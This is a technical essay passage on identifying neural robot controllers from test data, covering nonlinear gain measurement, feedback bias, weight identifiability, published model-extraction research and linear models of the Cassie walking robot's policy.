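A describing function gives a nonlinear system's gain for a sine wave as a function of the wave's amplitude. Like the best linear approximation, it replaces the system with a gain, but it makes the dependence on amplitude explicit. We can work it out for the clipped controller. Let x = A sin θ. While |x| is at most 0.5, the output is −2x, so the gain has size 2. If A is larger, the output stays at its limit from the angle α = arcsin(0.5/A) until x comes back down to 0.5. The clipped wave contains other frequencies, but the describing function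 keeps only the part at the original frequency. Integrating the output against sin θ over one cycle gives a gain of size

N(A) = (4/π)(α + sin α cos α).

At A = 1, α is 0.524 and the gain is about 1.22. At A = 2.5, the gain is about 0.51. The table compares these gains with the best linear gain for Gaussian noise of the same power, and with the ratio of output to input when x is constant. For the noise, the gain is twice the fraction of time that x is within 0.5 of zero.

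| Amplitude | Sine wave | Gaussian noise of equal power | Constant x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A fitted gain therefore applies only to a particular amplitude and type of signal, and a report that gives the gain without both is incomplete. The type of signal can matter for safety. In the earlier toy loop, the controller needs a gain above 1 to overcome the plant's drift. The loop runs away from any starting point beyond 1, but the sine-wave gain doesn't fall to 1 until an amplitude of about 1.24, so it overstates how large a displacement the loop can recover from. The column for constant x is the relevant one because a runaway system moves steadily in one direction.

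Engineers can extend describing functions to cover frequencies that appear in a system's output but not in its input. Schoukens and colleagues report such measurements on a sledge held by dry friction. While the sledge stuck, it behaved like a stiff linear spring. When it began to slide, the response at three times the input frequency rose sharply. The experimenters repeated the test at several amplitudes and frequencies and could see which inputs made the sledge slip. Engineers could use the same approach to find the input amplitude at which a neural controller starts to behave differently.

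### Why feedback biases simple fits

So far, the tester has fed the controller directly. In a closed loop, a correlation between x and u reflects both the controller and the plant. Suppose that, at some frequency, the plant follows x = Gu + v, where v is an outside disturbance. The controller follows u = −Cx + d, where d is anything else that affects its actions, such as a sensor the tester didn't log or randomness built into the policy. The obvious estimate of the controller's gain is the average of ux divided by the average of x². If G and C are real numbers, v and d are independent, and their powers are V and D, this estimate tends to

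(GD − CV)/(G²D + V).

Let G = 1 and C = 2, so the correct estimate is −2. If D is zero, the estimate is −2. If V is zero, the estimate is 1, which is the inverse of the plant's gain and does not depend on the controller. If V and D are equal, the estimate is −0.5, which makes the controller look a quarter as strong as it is. Collecting more data would not correct these errors, because the estimate would still converge to the wrong value.

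Schoukens and colleagues give the corresponding formula for measuring the plant instead of the controller. If disturbances dominate, a naive estimate of the plant converges to −1/C, the negative inverse of the controller's gain. People testing a controller have an advantage, because neural controllers often compute their actions exactly from their observations. If the log contains everything the network observes and its actions aren't random, D is zero and this bias disappears.

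Otherwise, the tester can add an external signal r that is independent of v and d. If the controller observes z = x + r instead of x, the tester divides the correlation of u with r by the correlation of z with r. The effects of v and d average out, leaving −C. The commands in Li and colleagues' model of the Cassie robot are also external signals, since the tester sets them.

Feedback also complicates the multisine method, because it carries distortion back to the input and puts power at frequencies that should have none. If the test signal is much stronger than the disturbances, the tester can estimate the response at those frequencies from neighbouring ones and subtract the part of the output that the feedback caused. Schoukens and colleagues did this for an operational amplifier, an electronic component with a gain so high that it only works inside a feedback loop. The distortion looked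 small until they made the correction, which showed that the odd distortion at low frequencies was as large as the output at the excited frequencies.

A loop can therefore behave almost linearly even if one of its components is strongly nonlinear. In some applications this is the goal. Floren, Classens and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven feedback linearisation using model predictive control*, designed a controller to make a nonlinear mechanical system respond linearly, and used the silent-frequency test to measure how well it succeeded. A nearly linear loop is thus poor evidence that a neural controller within it is nearly linear. If the plant is linear and the controller isn't, an analysis based on an external signal will show that the plant is linear, so the tester can attribute the distortion to the controller.

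### Choosing the next test from earlier results

The tests described so far are planned in advance. In active experiment design, the tester uses earlier results to choose the next input. For linear systems, the benefit depends on whether the uncertainty is concentrated in part of the system. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues give an example with one input and one uncertain coefficient, for which random noise is already optimal. They then add d inputs unconnected to the uncertain part. Noise spreads its power over all d + 1 inputs, so only a fraction 1/(d + 1) of it is useful. With 19 irrelevant inputs, 95% of the power is wasted. A designed signal can put all its power into the relevant input. *Hidden Convexity in Active Learning* (2025) gives an efficient method for designing such inputs during the experiment for ARX models, which are linear models that predict the next output from past outputs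 and inputs. It also bounds the error after finitely many samples.

A tester may first have to steer a nonlinear system into states that yield informative data. Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, simulated a system with two stable resting points and a barrier between them. Without a strong push, the system stays near one resting point and keeps yielding almost the same data. At each step, their planner estimated how much each of 200 candidate input sequences would reduce uncertainty about the dynamics across a chosen region. It applied only the first input of the best sequence, updated its model with the result and planned again.

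Each experiment had 250 samples and was repeated 20 times with different noise. The planner's inputs revealed much more about the system than white noise of the same power, and the planner generally did better when it planned further ahead. Pink noise, which has more of its power at low frequencies, was the best fixed signal because its sustained pushes could carry the system over the barrier. A fixed signal can therefore provide some of the benefit of planning if the tester knows enough to choose a good one. The simulation was easier than most real tests because the planner observed the full state without measurement error.

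Random inputs are sometimes enough even for nonlinear systems. In *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) study systems built from known nonlinear functions with unknown coefficients. If those functions are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, then under conditions on noise and stability the error in the estimated coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T samples. This is because a real-analytic function can't be zero over a region unless it is zero everywhere, so every term has some effect on the data. They prove that the constants in this result exist but give no general formula for them, so a term with a very small effect could still take an impractically long time to detect.

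The result also covers a plant that needs a controller to keep it stable, provided the controller is real-analytic too. This condition excludes clipped controllers and networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for all negative inputs.

Musavi and colleagues show what can go wrong without this property. In their example, x(t+1) = a·f(x(t) − 4) + b·u(t) + w(t), where the f term is zero unless x(t) exceeds 4. The test inputs u lie between −2 and 2, the disturbances w lie between −1 and 1, and a and b are both 1. Starting from zero, x can never exceed 3, whichever inputs the tester chooses within these limits. The estimate of b converges to the right value, but the estimate of a never moves from its initial guess. To estimate a, the tester would need larger inputs.

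### Informative tests and safe tests

On hardware, the tester may want to avoid larger inputs. A common compromise, which Musavi and colleagues analyse, is to leave a trusted controller running and add small random changes to its actions. The controller keeps the system within a bounded region while the changes supply excitation. But their example shows that keeping the state in a familiar region can also prevent the tester from seeing what happens outside it. The planner of Arbelaiz and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it limits the size of the inputs but not where they take the system. The trips across the barrier that make it efficient could break a real machine.

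A cautious tester can raise the amplitude gradually and watch the silent frequencies for distortion. In the toy loop, distortion would appear once x passed 0.5, and the loop can still recover from anything below 1, so the tester would have room to stop. This works because the motor reaches its limit well before the state becomes dangerous. A network whose output changed abruptly at x = 0.99 would give almost no warning, and training does not guarantee that a network's behaviour changes gradually.

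With query access, the tester can disconnect the controller from the plant and feed it extreme observations without risking the hardware. If the controller's actions depend only on the current observation, the tester also doesn't need to bring it into a particular state first. But to learn how the plant would react, the tester still needs a plant model or a test on the real machine.

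## What can data never reveal about a controller?

Better test inputs remove many errors, but some questions about a controller cannot be answered even with unlimited, noise-free data. Engineers call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely. A network's weights are often unidentifiable without any effect on safety. It is more serious when the data do not determine how the controller acts in states nobody recorded, or after events that happened before the recording began.

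### Different weights, same behaviour

We can write the clipped controller from the earlier examples (u = −2x, limited to between −1 and 1) as a network of two ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones:

u = 1 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.5) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

When x is below −0.5, both units are off and u is 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5, only the first unit is on and u is −2x. Above 0.5, both are on, the x terms cancel, and u is −1.

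Swapping the two units changes the list of weights but not the output. The output also stays the same if we multiply the first unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, which turns the middle term into −0.2·ReLU(10x + 5). *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows that reordering the units within a layer, or rescaling a unit in this way by any positive factor, preserves the function of every fully connected ReLU network. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) therefore treats networks that differ only by these changes as equivalent, and examines when finitely many samples determine the weights up to that equivalence. In Cassie's walking policy, which has two layers of 512 units, reordering alone gives more than 10^2,300 sets of weights that produce identical behavior.

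Some networks have further symmetries. The clipped controller also equals −1 + 2·ReLU(0.5 − x) − 2·ReLU(−0.5 − x), in which each unit is on exactly where its counterpart was off. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one version into the other. Rolnick and Körding describe another case, in which a unit is always off when the unit feeding it is on. A small change to the weight between them then does not change the output, so no query can determine that weight.

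All these networks respond identically to every input, so this ambiguity does not affect predictions of behaviour or bounds on it. It is a problem for anyone interpreting a single weight, because the factor of 10 above made one weight look important without changing what the controller does.

### Recovering a network from queries

Up to these symmetries, a tester with query access can often recover the whole network. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, and its slope changes only where some unit switches on or off. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches along a straight line, and the equation of that line gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign. A deeper unit's switching boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two units.

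Rolnick and Körding prove that this works for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth under two main conditions. The network's slope must change at every boundary, and the boundaries of any two connected units must cross. The theorem also excludes a set of weights that a random draw would almost never produce. In their experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. They also cite Fefferman's 1994 proof of a similar uniqueness result for networks with smooth tanh units.

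Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the task as codebreaking. Their basic measurement compares the output at a point with the outputs a small distance ε to either side:

[f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)]/ε.

This is zero wherever the function is locally straight. For the clipped controller at x = 0.5, with ε = 0.1, it is (−1 − 0.8 + 2)/0.1 = 2, which is the product of the second unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The measurement gives only the product, as we expect from the rescaling symmetry. With several inputs, the attacker repeats the measurement in different directions to find the ratios between a unit's incoming weights. Once one layer is known, the attacker calculates its effect and moves on to the next.

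Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many units are in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption. One of its methods guesses a layer's width as 1, then 2, and so on. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each extra unit. The paper's methods recovered the architecture of every network tested, and the largest in the table below took between 44 minutes and two and a half hours.

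| Recovered by | Inputs | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 80 | 40 and 20 units | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 784 | 128 units | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shen and colleagues | 784 | 64 and 64 units | 54,912 | 8–14 million | 1–2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Depth has been a bigger obstacle than these figures suggest. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that this experiment started with the sizes of the weights known and recovered only their signs. In practice, the existing method for finding the sizes failed beyond about the third layer. Liu and colleagues traced the failures to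 equations that didn't contain enough information and to the attack wrongly assigning deeper units to the current layer. After fixing both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

Few robot controllers would be this easy to query. The attacks need freely chosen inputs and very precise outputs, typically from 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the attacks don't apply to its larger image-processing networks, which compute in 16 bits. Rolnick and Körding say that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method, so a policy that picks its actions partly at random would probably defeat it too. Size is also a limit. The largest set of weights between two hidden layers in the table has 4,096 entries, compared with 262,144 in Cassie's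 policy.

The task is harder still if the controller outputs only a choice from a list, such as "left" or "right". *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) studies the equivalent problem for image classifiers that output only a label. Some units in trained networks stayed on through a great many queries, and the number of queries needed to switch some units off grew exponentially with depth. Ignoring these units ruins the copy, so Ito and colleagues infer their effect from the next layer. The copy then matches the original as long as those units stay on, as they almost always do on random inputs. On a rare input that switches one off, the controller may act differently from its copy.

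Even a perfect recovery of a controller's weights does not explain the controller. The tester gets as many unnamed units as the developer has, in an arbitrary order and at an arbitrary scale. Having the weights does let the tester use methods of analysis that need them.

### Logs from normal operation

People who have only logs face a more serious problem, because controllers that agree in every recorded state can disagree elsewhere. Suppose a controller balances a pole by applying u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, where x₁ is the pole's lean and x₂ is the rate at which the lean changes. If x₂ = −2x₁ in every record, then u = −(k₁ − 2k₂)x₁, so the log determines k₁ − 2k₂ but neither gain separately. The gains (k₁, k₂) = (3, 1) and (5, 2) both give u = −x₁, as does every pair of the form (1 + 2k₂, k₂).

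A feedback loop can produce such a log by itself. Suppose the lean accelerates at x₁ − 2x₂ + u, where the x₁ term comes from gravity and the −2x₂ term from friction. With u = −x₁, the acceleration is −2x₂, and a pole that starts with x₂ = −2x₁ keeps that ratio as it returns to upright. Repeating the run from other starts with the same ratio adds no information.

The difference between the two pairs of gains matters if someone puts a weight on the pole and the pull of gravity rises from x₁ to 4x₁. A controller with gains (5, 2) still balances the pole, but with gains (3, 1) the push is weaker than the pull, so the pole falls. Both controllers fit the log perfectly, so we can't tell from the log which one we have.

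Real records scatter around the line, so the gains are usually uncertain rather than undetermined. If departures from the line are 1% as large as x₁ and unrelated to it, noise in the recorded actions makes the standard error of k₂ 100 times that of k₁ − 2k₂. Enough data would determine both gains if the controller were linear, but we can't assume that a neural controller is. The rule u = −x₁ + c(2x₁ + x₂)² fits the original log exactly for every value of c, because the squared term is zero on the line.

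### Using knowledge of the reward

*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) studies an attacker who watches a neural controller but can't choose its inputs. The attacker wants a copy whose action is within a chosen tolerance of the original's in every possible state. Sajid and colleagues point out that recorded states and actions alone can't provide this, because the records may miss parts of the state space. This problem arises before the question of how many samples a guaranteed bound would need.

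They therefore gave the attacker information about how the controller was trained. The attacker knows the network's architecture and a bounded range that contains its weights, and can estimate the total reward that any set of weights would earn, with a known limit on the error. The policy must have no memory, and its actions must change smoothly with its weights. Training must have stopped at a maximum of the expected reward, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement.

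The attack has two phases. Before seeing any data from the controller, the attacker evaluates the reward on a grid of possible weights and estimates how it changes with each weight. A solver then lists candidate networks at which this rate of change could be zero, given the error limits. In the second phase, the attacker watches the real controller and discards every candidate whose action differs from the recorded one by more than the tolerance. If the assumptions hold, at least one remaining candidate matches the controller within the tolerance everywhere.

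| | Pendulum | Car in a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance on the action | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates before observation | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates left after 150 observations | 1–13 (average 4.24) | 2–23 (average 6.13) |
| Largest sampled error of the best candidate shown | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The ranges and averages in the table come from 25 runs with different starting states. In one run with the car, three candidates survived. One of them, number 3599, stayed within the tolerance along the whole recorded path but exceeded it in other states. Sajid and colleagues could see this because they could compare it with the true controller. An attacker without the true controller would know only that at least one of the three was good.

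The theorem does prove a bound, but the experiments support it less firmly than the table might suggest. Sajid and colleagues estimated several of the bound's constants from data and measured the largest errors on random samples of states. Training also often stops before it reaches an exact maximum. The method would also be very hard to scale up. The pendulum network has 11 parameters, so a grid with two values for each has 2,048 points. The same grid for the weights between the two layers of Cassie's policy would have more than 10^78,000 points.

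### A linear model beside a neural network

An engineer who wants a readable model may fit a linear rule and add a neural network to capture whatever the rule misses. The data may not determine the linear coefficients, even though they look like the part of the controller that a person can understand. Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues (2022) show this in *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* for feedforward controllers, which calculate a machine's input from the path it should follow.

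In one example, a linear part that uses the desired position r and its rate of change runs in parallel with a small ReLU network. The recorded path varies enough to determine both linear coefficients if there were no network, but r and its rate of change are always positive. Suppose the correct output is 2r. The linear part could supply all of it, or it could supply 5r while the network supplies −3·ReLU(r), and both models would output 2r on every recorded point. At r = −1, the network's term is zero, so the second model outputs −5 instead of the correct −2. A linear coefficient of −2 with a network term of 4·ReLU(r) fits the data just as well, but at r = −1 it outputs +2, which has the wrong sign.

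Also recording negative positions would rule out these two models. It would not make the linear coefficient unique, because ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r) = r for every r, so we could still move any multiple of r between the linear part and a network with two units. This second ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but it means we can learn nothing about the controller from the coefficient alone.

Kon and colleagues solve the problem by changing the measure of fit to penalise any part of the network's output that the linear model could have produced, so the linear model explains as much as possible. This makes the coefficients unique and suits machines whose physics is mostly linear. But the coefficients are unique only because the engineer prefers one of many equally good fits, so they wouldn't show that a learned controller itself works that way.

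### One behaviour, several goals

Data also cannot fully determine a controller's goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a controller brings a position x to zero while minimising the total over time of q₁x² + q₂v² + u², where v is the velocity. Adding a term c·x·v appears to penalise movement away from the target. But since v is the rate of change of x, the total of x·v over the whole run is −x(0)²/2 for every controller that ends at x = 0. The new term therefore adds the same amount to each controller's cost, and the best controller is the same for any c.

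This applies to the pendulum example from Porcari and colleagues. Their inferred cost was close to (3.42θ + 5.32ω)², which favours a smooth return at a particular rate. Expanding the square gives a term in θω, and by the argument above, dropping it leaves the optimal behaviour essentially unchanged. The cost then penalises angle and speed, with no preferred rate of return.

The goal we infer also depends on what we believe about the plant. Suppose we observe the rule u = −2x. If the plant drifts away from zero as dx/dt = x + u, this rule brings x back to zero with the least effort, and the cost it minimizes puts no weight on deviation. If the plant has no drift, so that dx/dt = u, the same rule is optimal for a cost of 4x² + u².

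Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, prove that the cost is unique under stricter conditions. The plant must be linear and known, and the controls must be able to steer it to any state. They fix the weight on effort so that the whole cost cannot be multiplied by a constant. The controller plans towards a deadline, and its longest planning period must exceed the number of state variables. The recorded runs must also start in every direction from the origin. Their estimate then converges to the true cost as the number of runs grows, even with noise of known strength.

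Recovering the cost here depends largely on the deadline. With position and velocity as the states, a quadratic cost has three weights (on x², v² and x·v), while a fixed linear rule has only two gains. A controller with a deadline changes its gains as the deadline approaches, and the sequence of gains provides the missing information. A walking policy that responds the same way at every moment gives no such sequence. We also don't usually know that it minimises a quadratic cost, or even that training found the best policy for the reward its designers chose.

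### Events older than the experiment

The attack by Sajid and colleagues requires a policy without memory, and the query methods treat the network as a fixed function of its input. A controller with memory can respond differently to the same observation, depending on what happened earlier. Suppose a controller in the toy loop dx/dt = x + u uses u = −2x until x first exceeds 0.9, and u = −0.5x from then on. It always looks safe in tests that keep x within 0.4 of zero. But after one disturbance pushes x above 0.9, the controller is too weak to overcome the drift, even close to zero.

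Query access helps only partly. A tester who feeds the controller x = 2 discovers the switch but also triggers it. Unless the tester can reset the memory, the original behaviour is gone and further tests measure only the behaviour after the switch. A tester may also receive a controller whose memory has already switched, and never see how it behaved before.

The trigger can be elapsed time instead of an unusual input. A 32-bit memory can count more than four billion steps, which takes 2.7 years at 50 actions per second. If the controller changed its behaviour at the end of the count, no shorter test could distinguish it from one that never changes, whether or not someone had hidden the counter on purpose. Training is unlikely to produce such a precise counter by accident. It could more plausibly produce a unit that adds up a small sensor error for hours until the total is large enough to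 affect the action.

Testing becomes feasible if the controller's memory is known to fade. If the influence of an old input shrinks by at least 10% at every step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, so a tester can concentrate on histories of that length and allow for a small error. But the tester can't establish from a record alone that the memory fades, because an influence that has disappeared for 100 steps could still return later, so some knowledge of how the controller stores information is also needed.

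Cassie's policy is easier in this respect because its network receives only four time steps of past states and actions. A tester who can set all of those inputs doesn't need a longer history to learn what the network will do next. On the running robot, though, older events can still affect the next action through the robot's present state and the policy's recent actions, which are both among the network's inputs.

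## What has identification found in robots trained by reinforcement learning?

Li and colleagues found that the robot Cassie and its walking policy together respond to commands in a fairly simple way, which they described with four short linear equations, although the policy's weights would be very hard to recover. Other groups have since modelled other walking robots, and their results suggest that this simplicity depends on how the policy was trained and where the robot walks.

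### Four linear equations for a walking robot

Random commands could make a life-size robot fall, so Li and colleagues ran their tests in simulation. The policy had learned to walk in the MuJoCo simulator, and they tested it in a different one, built in Simulink. Each 500-second test varied one of the four commands and held the others constant. The varied command consisted of 200 seconds of random steps, 200 seconds of random ramps and a 100-second chirp that rose from 0 to 1 Hz.

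They tested two versions of the policy. One is the network of two 512-unit layers described earlier. The other adds two convolutional layers that summarise the last two seconds of the robot's states and actions. For this second version, the fitted model of forward speed is

Y(s)/U(s) = (0.4694s² + 6.089s + 8.697)/(s³ + 6.432s² + 11.03s + 8.274),

where U is the commanded speed and Y the measured speed. Setting s to zero gives the steady gain, 8.697/8.274, or about 1.05, so a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second settles at about 1.05. The denominator is zero at s = −4.32 and at s = −1.05 ± 0.90i. The first pole contributes a part of the response that fades with a time constant of 0.23 seconds. The other two contribute a slow swing that fades with a time constant of 0.95 seconds, so it has almost vanished before it completes a cycle. After a change of command, the modelled speed settles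 within about four seconds.

The other three models also have three poles each. The table gives their steady gains, calculated from the printed equations, and the reported fits.

| Output | Steady gain | Fit | Fit after filtering the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1.05 | 79.67% | not reported |
| Sideways speed | 0.61 | 55.87% | 83.03% |
| Walking height | 0.98 | 85.67% | not reported |
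| Turning rate | 0.92 | 65.58% | 81.77% |

A fit of 80% means the model's typical error is a fifth of the output's typical variation around its average. A model that always predicted the average would score zero. The sideways fit is low because Cassie's body sways a lot from side to side as it walks, and filtering out the fast part of the measured motion improves the fit. The sideways model has a steady gain of only 0.61. If this model is right, a robot told to move sideways at 0.3 metres per second moves at about 0.18.

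The linear models became less accurate when the chirp's frequency passed about 0.6 Hz. Cassie takes 1.25 steps per second, so 0.6 Hz is close to one cycle for every two steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy can't change its speed faster than the robot can complete a left step and a right step. The robot can change its height at any time by bending or straightening its supporting leg, and walking height showed no obvious loss of linearity, which supports this explanation. By 0.6 Hz the robot was already barely following speed commands, since the forward-speed model predicts a swing in speed only 27% as large as the commanded one and about half a second late.

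### Does one command disturb the others?

Four separate equations are enough only if each command affects just its own output. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted each model to data in which one command followed a chirp and the others stayed constant. They then recorded new data in which a second command also followed a chirp, and checked whether the model still predicted its output. In the table, each row is a model and each column is the second command. Figures in brackets use only the data below 0.6 Hz.

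| Model of | Fitted alone | With forward chirp | With sideways chirp | With height chirp | With turning chirp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 82.86% | – | 78.81% | 66.17% | 57.98% (67.88%) |
| Sideways speed | 80.08% | 45.65% (69.36%) | – | 80.65% | 77.76% |
| Height | 83.19% | 47.85% (54.29%) | 81.12% | – | 80.11% |
| Turning rate | 83.6% | 53.87% (61.75%) | 79.39% | 74.5% | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that the four outputs are decoupled as long as commands change slowly. The table supports this well for sideways speed, height and turning rate, which hardly disturb one another, but much less well for forward speed. When forward speed varies, the height model's fit falls from 83% to 54% even below 0.6 Hz, so its error is about 2.7 times as large. A planner that commands the robot to crouch while braking would rely on one of the weakest predictions in the table.

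### Why the loop is nearly linear

Li and colleagues also compared the sideways response under four policies. Two had trained from scratch on about 400 million samples, with different rewards and network structures. The third started from one of these and trained on a new reward for 30 million samples, and the fourth continued that training to 100 million. A linear model fitted the third, partly trained policy poorly, especially above 0.6 Hz, but fitted the other three reasonably well below that frequency. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using linearity as a sign that training has converged.

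None of the rewards included a term for linear behaviour, and Li and colleagues wonder whether reinforcement learning tends to linearise the systems it controls. At least part of the result has a less surprising explanation. These policies learned to follow commands, and if a robot followed every command perfectly, its output would equal its input. It would then be a linear system with a gain of 1, however nonlinear the network inside it. Better training would therefore bring the loop closer to linear simply by making the robot follow commands more accurately. On this account, we shouldn't expect the same result from a policy with a different kind of task, such as getting up after a fall. Li and colleagues also say that their finding may hold only for systems whose nonlinearity a suitable controller could cancel.

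### A planner built on the model

The equations had a practical use. Li and colleagues gave them to a planner that had to steer Cassie between obstacles and under an arch. The planner treated the robot and the obstacles as cylinders, used the linear model to predict the robot's path over the next two seconds, and chose the commands with the lowest cost. A control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly a safety margin may shrink, kept the path away from obstacles. If dₖ measures the margin at step k, the rule is

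dₖ₊₁ ≥ ωαdₖ,

with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8 and ω = 1, the margin could lose at most a fifth of its value per step. The planner could lower ω at a cost, which permits a faster approach, but since ω can't be negative the predicted margin can't be either.

A filter removed the parts of each command above 0.5 Hz to keep the robot in the range where the model works, but this also slows the robot's response to commands. A first-order filter with this cutoff has a time constant of 0.32 seconds, so a robot walking at 1 metre per second would travel roughly 0.3 metres further after an order to stop.

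In a simulation that included the robot's depth camera, Cassie reached about 1 metre per second in open space, slowed near obstacles and crouched to pass under the arch. Planning two seconds ahead took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, at least five times faster than with an earlier nonlinear model. The robot finished the course in about 25 seconds. An earlier system took 50, but it also used a different walking controller, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the linear model. Cassie didn't collide with anything in five runs from random starting conditions, but that is too few to rule out frequent collisions. A robot that collided in 45% of runs would still complete five without a collision about one time in twenty.

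### How far ahead does the model predict?

According to Li and colleagues, the reported fits come from using one measurement to predict the next five samples, in data recorded at 2 kHz. Those five samples span 2.5 milliseconds, while one of Cassie's steps takes 0.8 seconds, 320 times as long. Taken at face value, the fits therefore give almost no information about where the robot will be after its next step.

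However, the linear models' fits of 56% to 86% on the unfiltered data are oddly low for such a short horizon. If we predicted only that the output would keep its last measured value, the typical error for a sine wave of frequency f and a short horizon h would be 2πfh times the size of the signal. At 0.6 Hz this is 0.9%, which gives a fit of 99%, and even at 5 Hz the fit would be 92%.

One possible explanation is that the predictions made little use of the measurements. If an engineer fits a transfer function without modelling the noise, its predictions don't use past outputs, so a five-sample prediction is the same as a simulation of the whole record. If that happened here, the evidence is much stronger than the stated horizon suggests, because the models tracked the robot for 500 seconds without correction from measurements. Reporting the errors one step and several steps ahead, alongside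 the error from guessing that the output keeps its last value, would settle the question.

### What stable poles say about falls

For both versions of the policy, all the poles of the fitted models have negative real parts. Li and colleagues think this helps explain why the policy is so robust on the real robot, where it once recovered after almost falling. They also mention that the loop might return to normal walking from a large range of states, or even from any state.

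The poles are weak evidence for this. A linear model with stable poles recovers from every disturbance, however large, and no walking robot does that. The models describe four outputs of a robot that was walking, but whether it falls depends on things the models leave out, such as how far the body leans and where the next foot lands. The test of the toy loop in the first section had the same limitation. The fit near zero was perfect and stable, but it gave no information about the runaway beyond 1.

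A record of successful walking may force the fitted poles to be stable. Li and colleagues let their software choose an unstable model if it fitted better. But if the fit compared a simulation with the full record, an unstable pole of only +0.05 per second would multiply its part of the output by about 70 billion over 500 seconds. No such model could match a robot whose speed stayed within normal limits. Stable poles would then be evidence only of the already known fact that the robot didn't fall during the test.

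The equations can still reveal problems that are hard to see in a video. For the policy without the two-second history, the models of forward and sideways speed have zeros (values of s at which the numerator is zero) with positive real parts. A system with such a zero can first move the wrong way, so a robot told to speed up might briefly slow down. Li and colleagues warn that a planner for this version of the policy needs careful design.

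### Does a guarantee for the model apply to the robot?

The barrier rule guarantees that the model's predicted path avoids the obstacles. Guaranteeing that the robot avoids them too requires a bound on how far its path can differ from the prediction. For example, if the robot's speed never differed from the model's by more than 0.1 metres per second, and its heading matched exactly, a two-second plan would be wrong by at most 0.2 metres, and a buffer of that width would be enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the model and the loop, and they added a buffer around the obstacles. But they had no bound on the error from which to calculate the buffer's width, since an average fit of 80% doesn't provide one, and they leave a formal guarantee for the robot to future work.

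The data for the models also came from a simulator, so there is a second gap, between the simulator and the machine. Xu and Tran (2025) give a small example of this gap in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two neural controllers to balance a pole on a cart, one on a simplified linear model and the other on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment. Both worked in simulation. The controller trained on the linear model even balanced the pole in a simulation of the detailed model, although the cart swung slightly beyond its permitted 0.2 metres. On the real equipment that controller failed, while the one trained on the detailed model worked.

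Cassie's policy has a better record than this, because it has walked on the real robot. But we can't infer from its success there whether the four fitted equations describe the real robot. To find out, someone would have to repeat the identification on hardware.

### Has anyone repeated the linearity finding?

Later studies have confirmed that low-dimensional models of walking robots are useful, but not that such robots are generally linear. In *Safe Navigation of Bipedal Robots via Koopman Operator-Based Model Predictive Control*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that bipeds can behave nonlinearly even under simple velocity commands. They keep the equations linear by adding variables. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + y², dy/dt = −y is nonlinear, but defining z = y² gives dx/dt = −x + z, dy/dt = −y, dz/dt = −2z, which is linear in three variables. Kim and colleagues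 learned suitable extra variables from data and used the resulting model for navigation, as the Cassie study did. Their use of extra variables suggests that a plain linear model of the robot's speed wasn't good enough for them.

*When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Zongtan Li, July 2026) modelled three publicly available policies that control robots on simulated rough ground: the four-legged Go2 and ANYmal-D, and the H1 humanoid. The model, itself a neural network, takes the policy's current observation and a possible command, and predicts the robot's movement, effort and body height over the next 16 time steps. Li measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. On new episodes with the Go2, R² was 0.94 for distance moved, 0.93 for turning and 0.75 for effort. With a quarter of the data, about a minute of parallel simulation, R² was still 0.92 for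 distance but fell to 0.62 for effort.

When Zongtan Li trained a model only on segments of good walking, R² for sideways movement fell to −1.9, which means the squared error was 2.9 times that of always predicting the average. Good segments contain too few of the stumbles and slips that the model also has to predict. The Cassie data were collected for a different purpose, but a model fitted to orderly walking is likely to have the same weakness.

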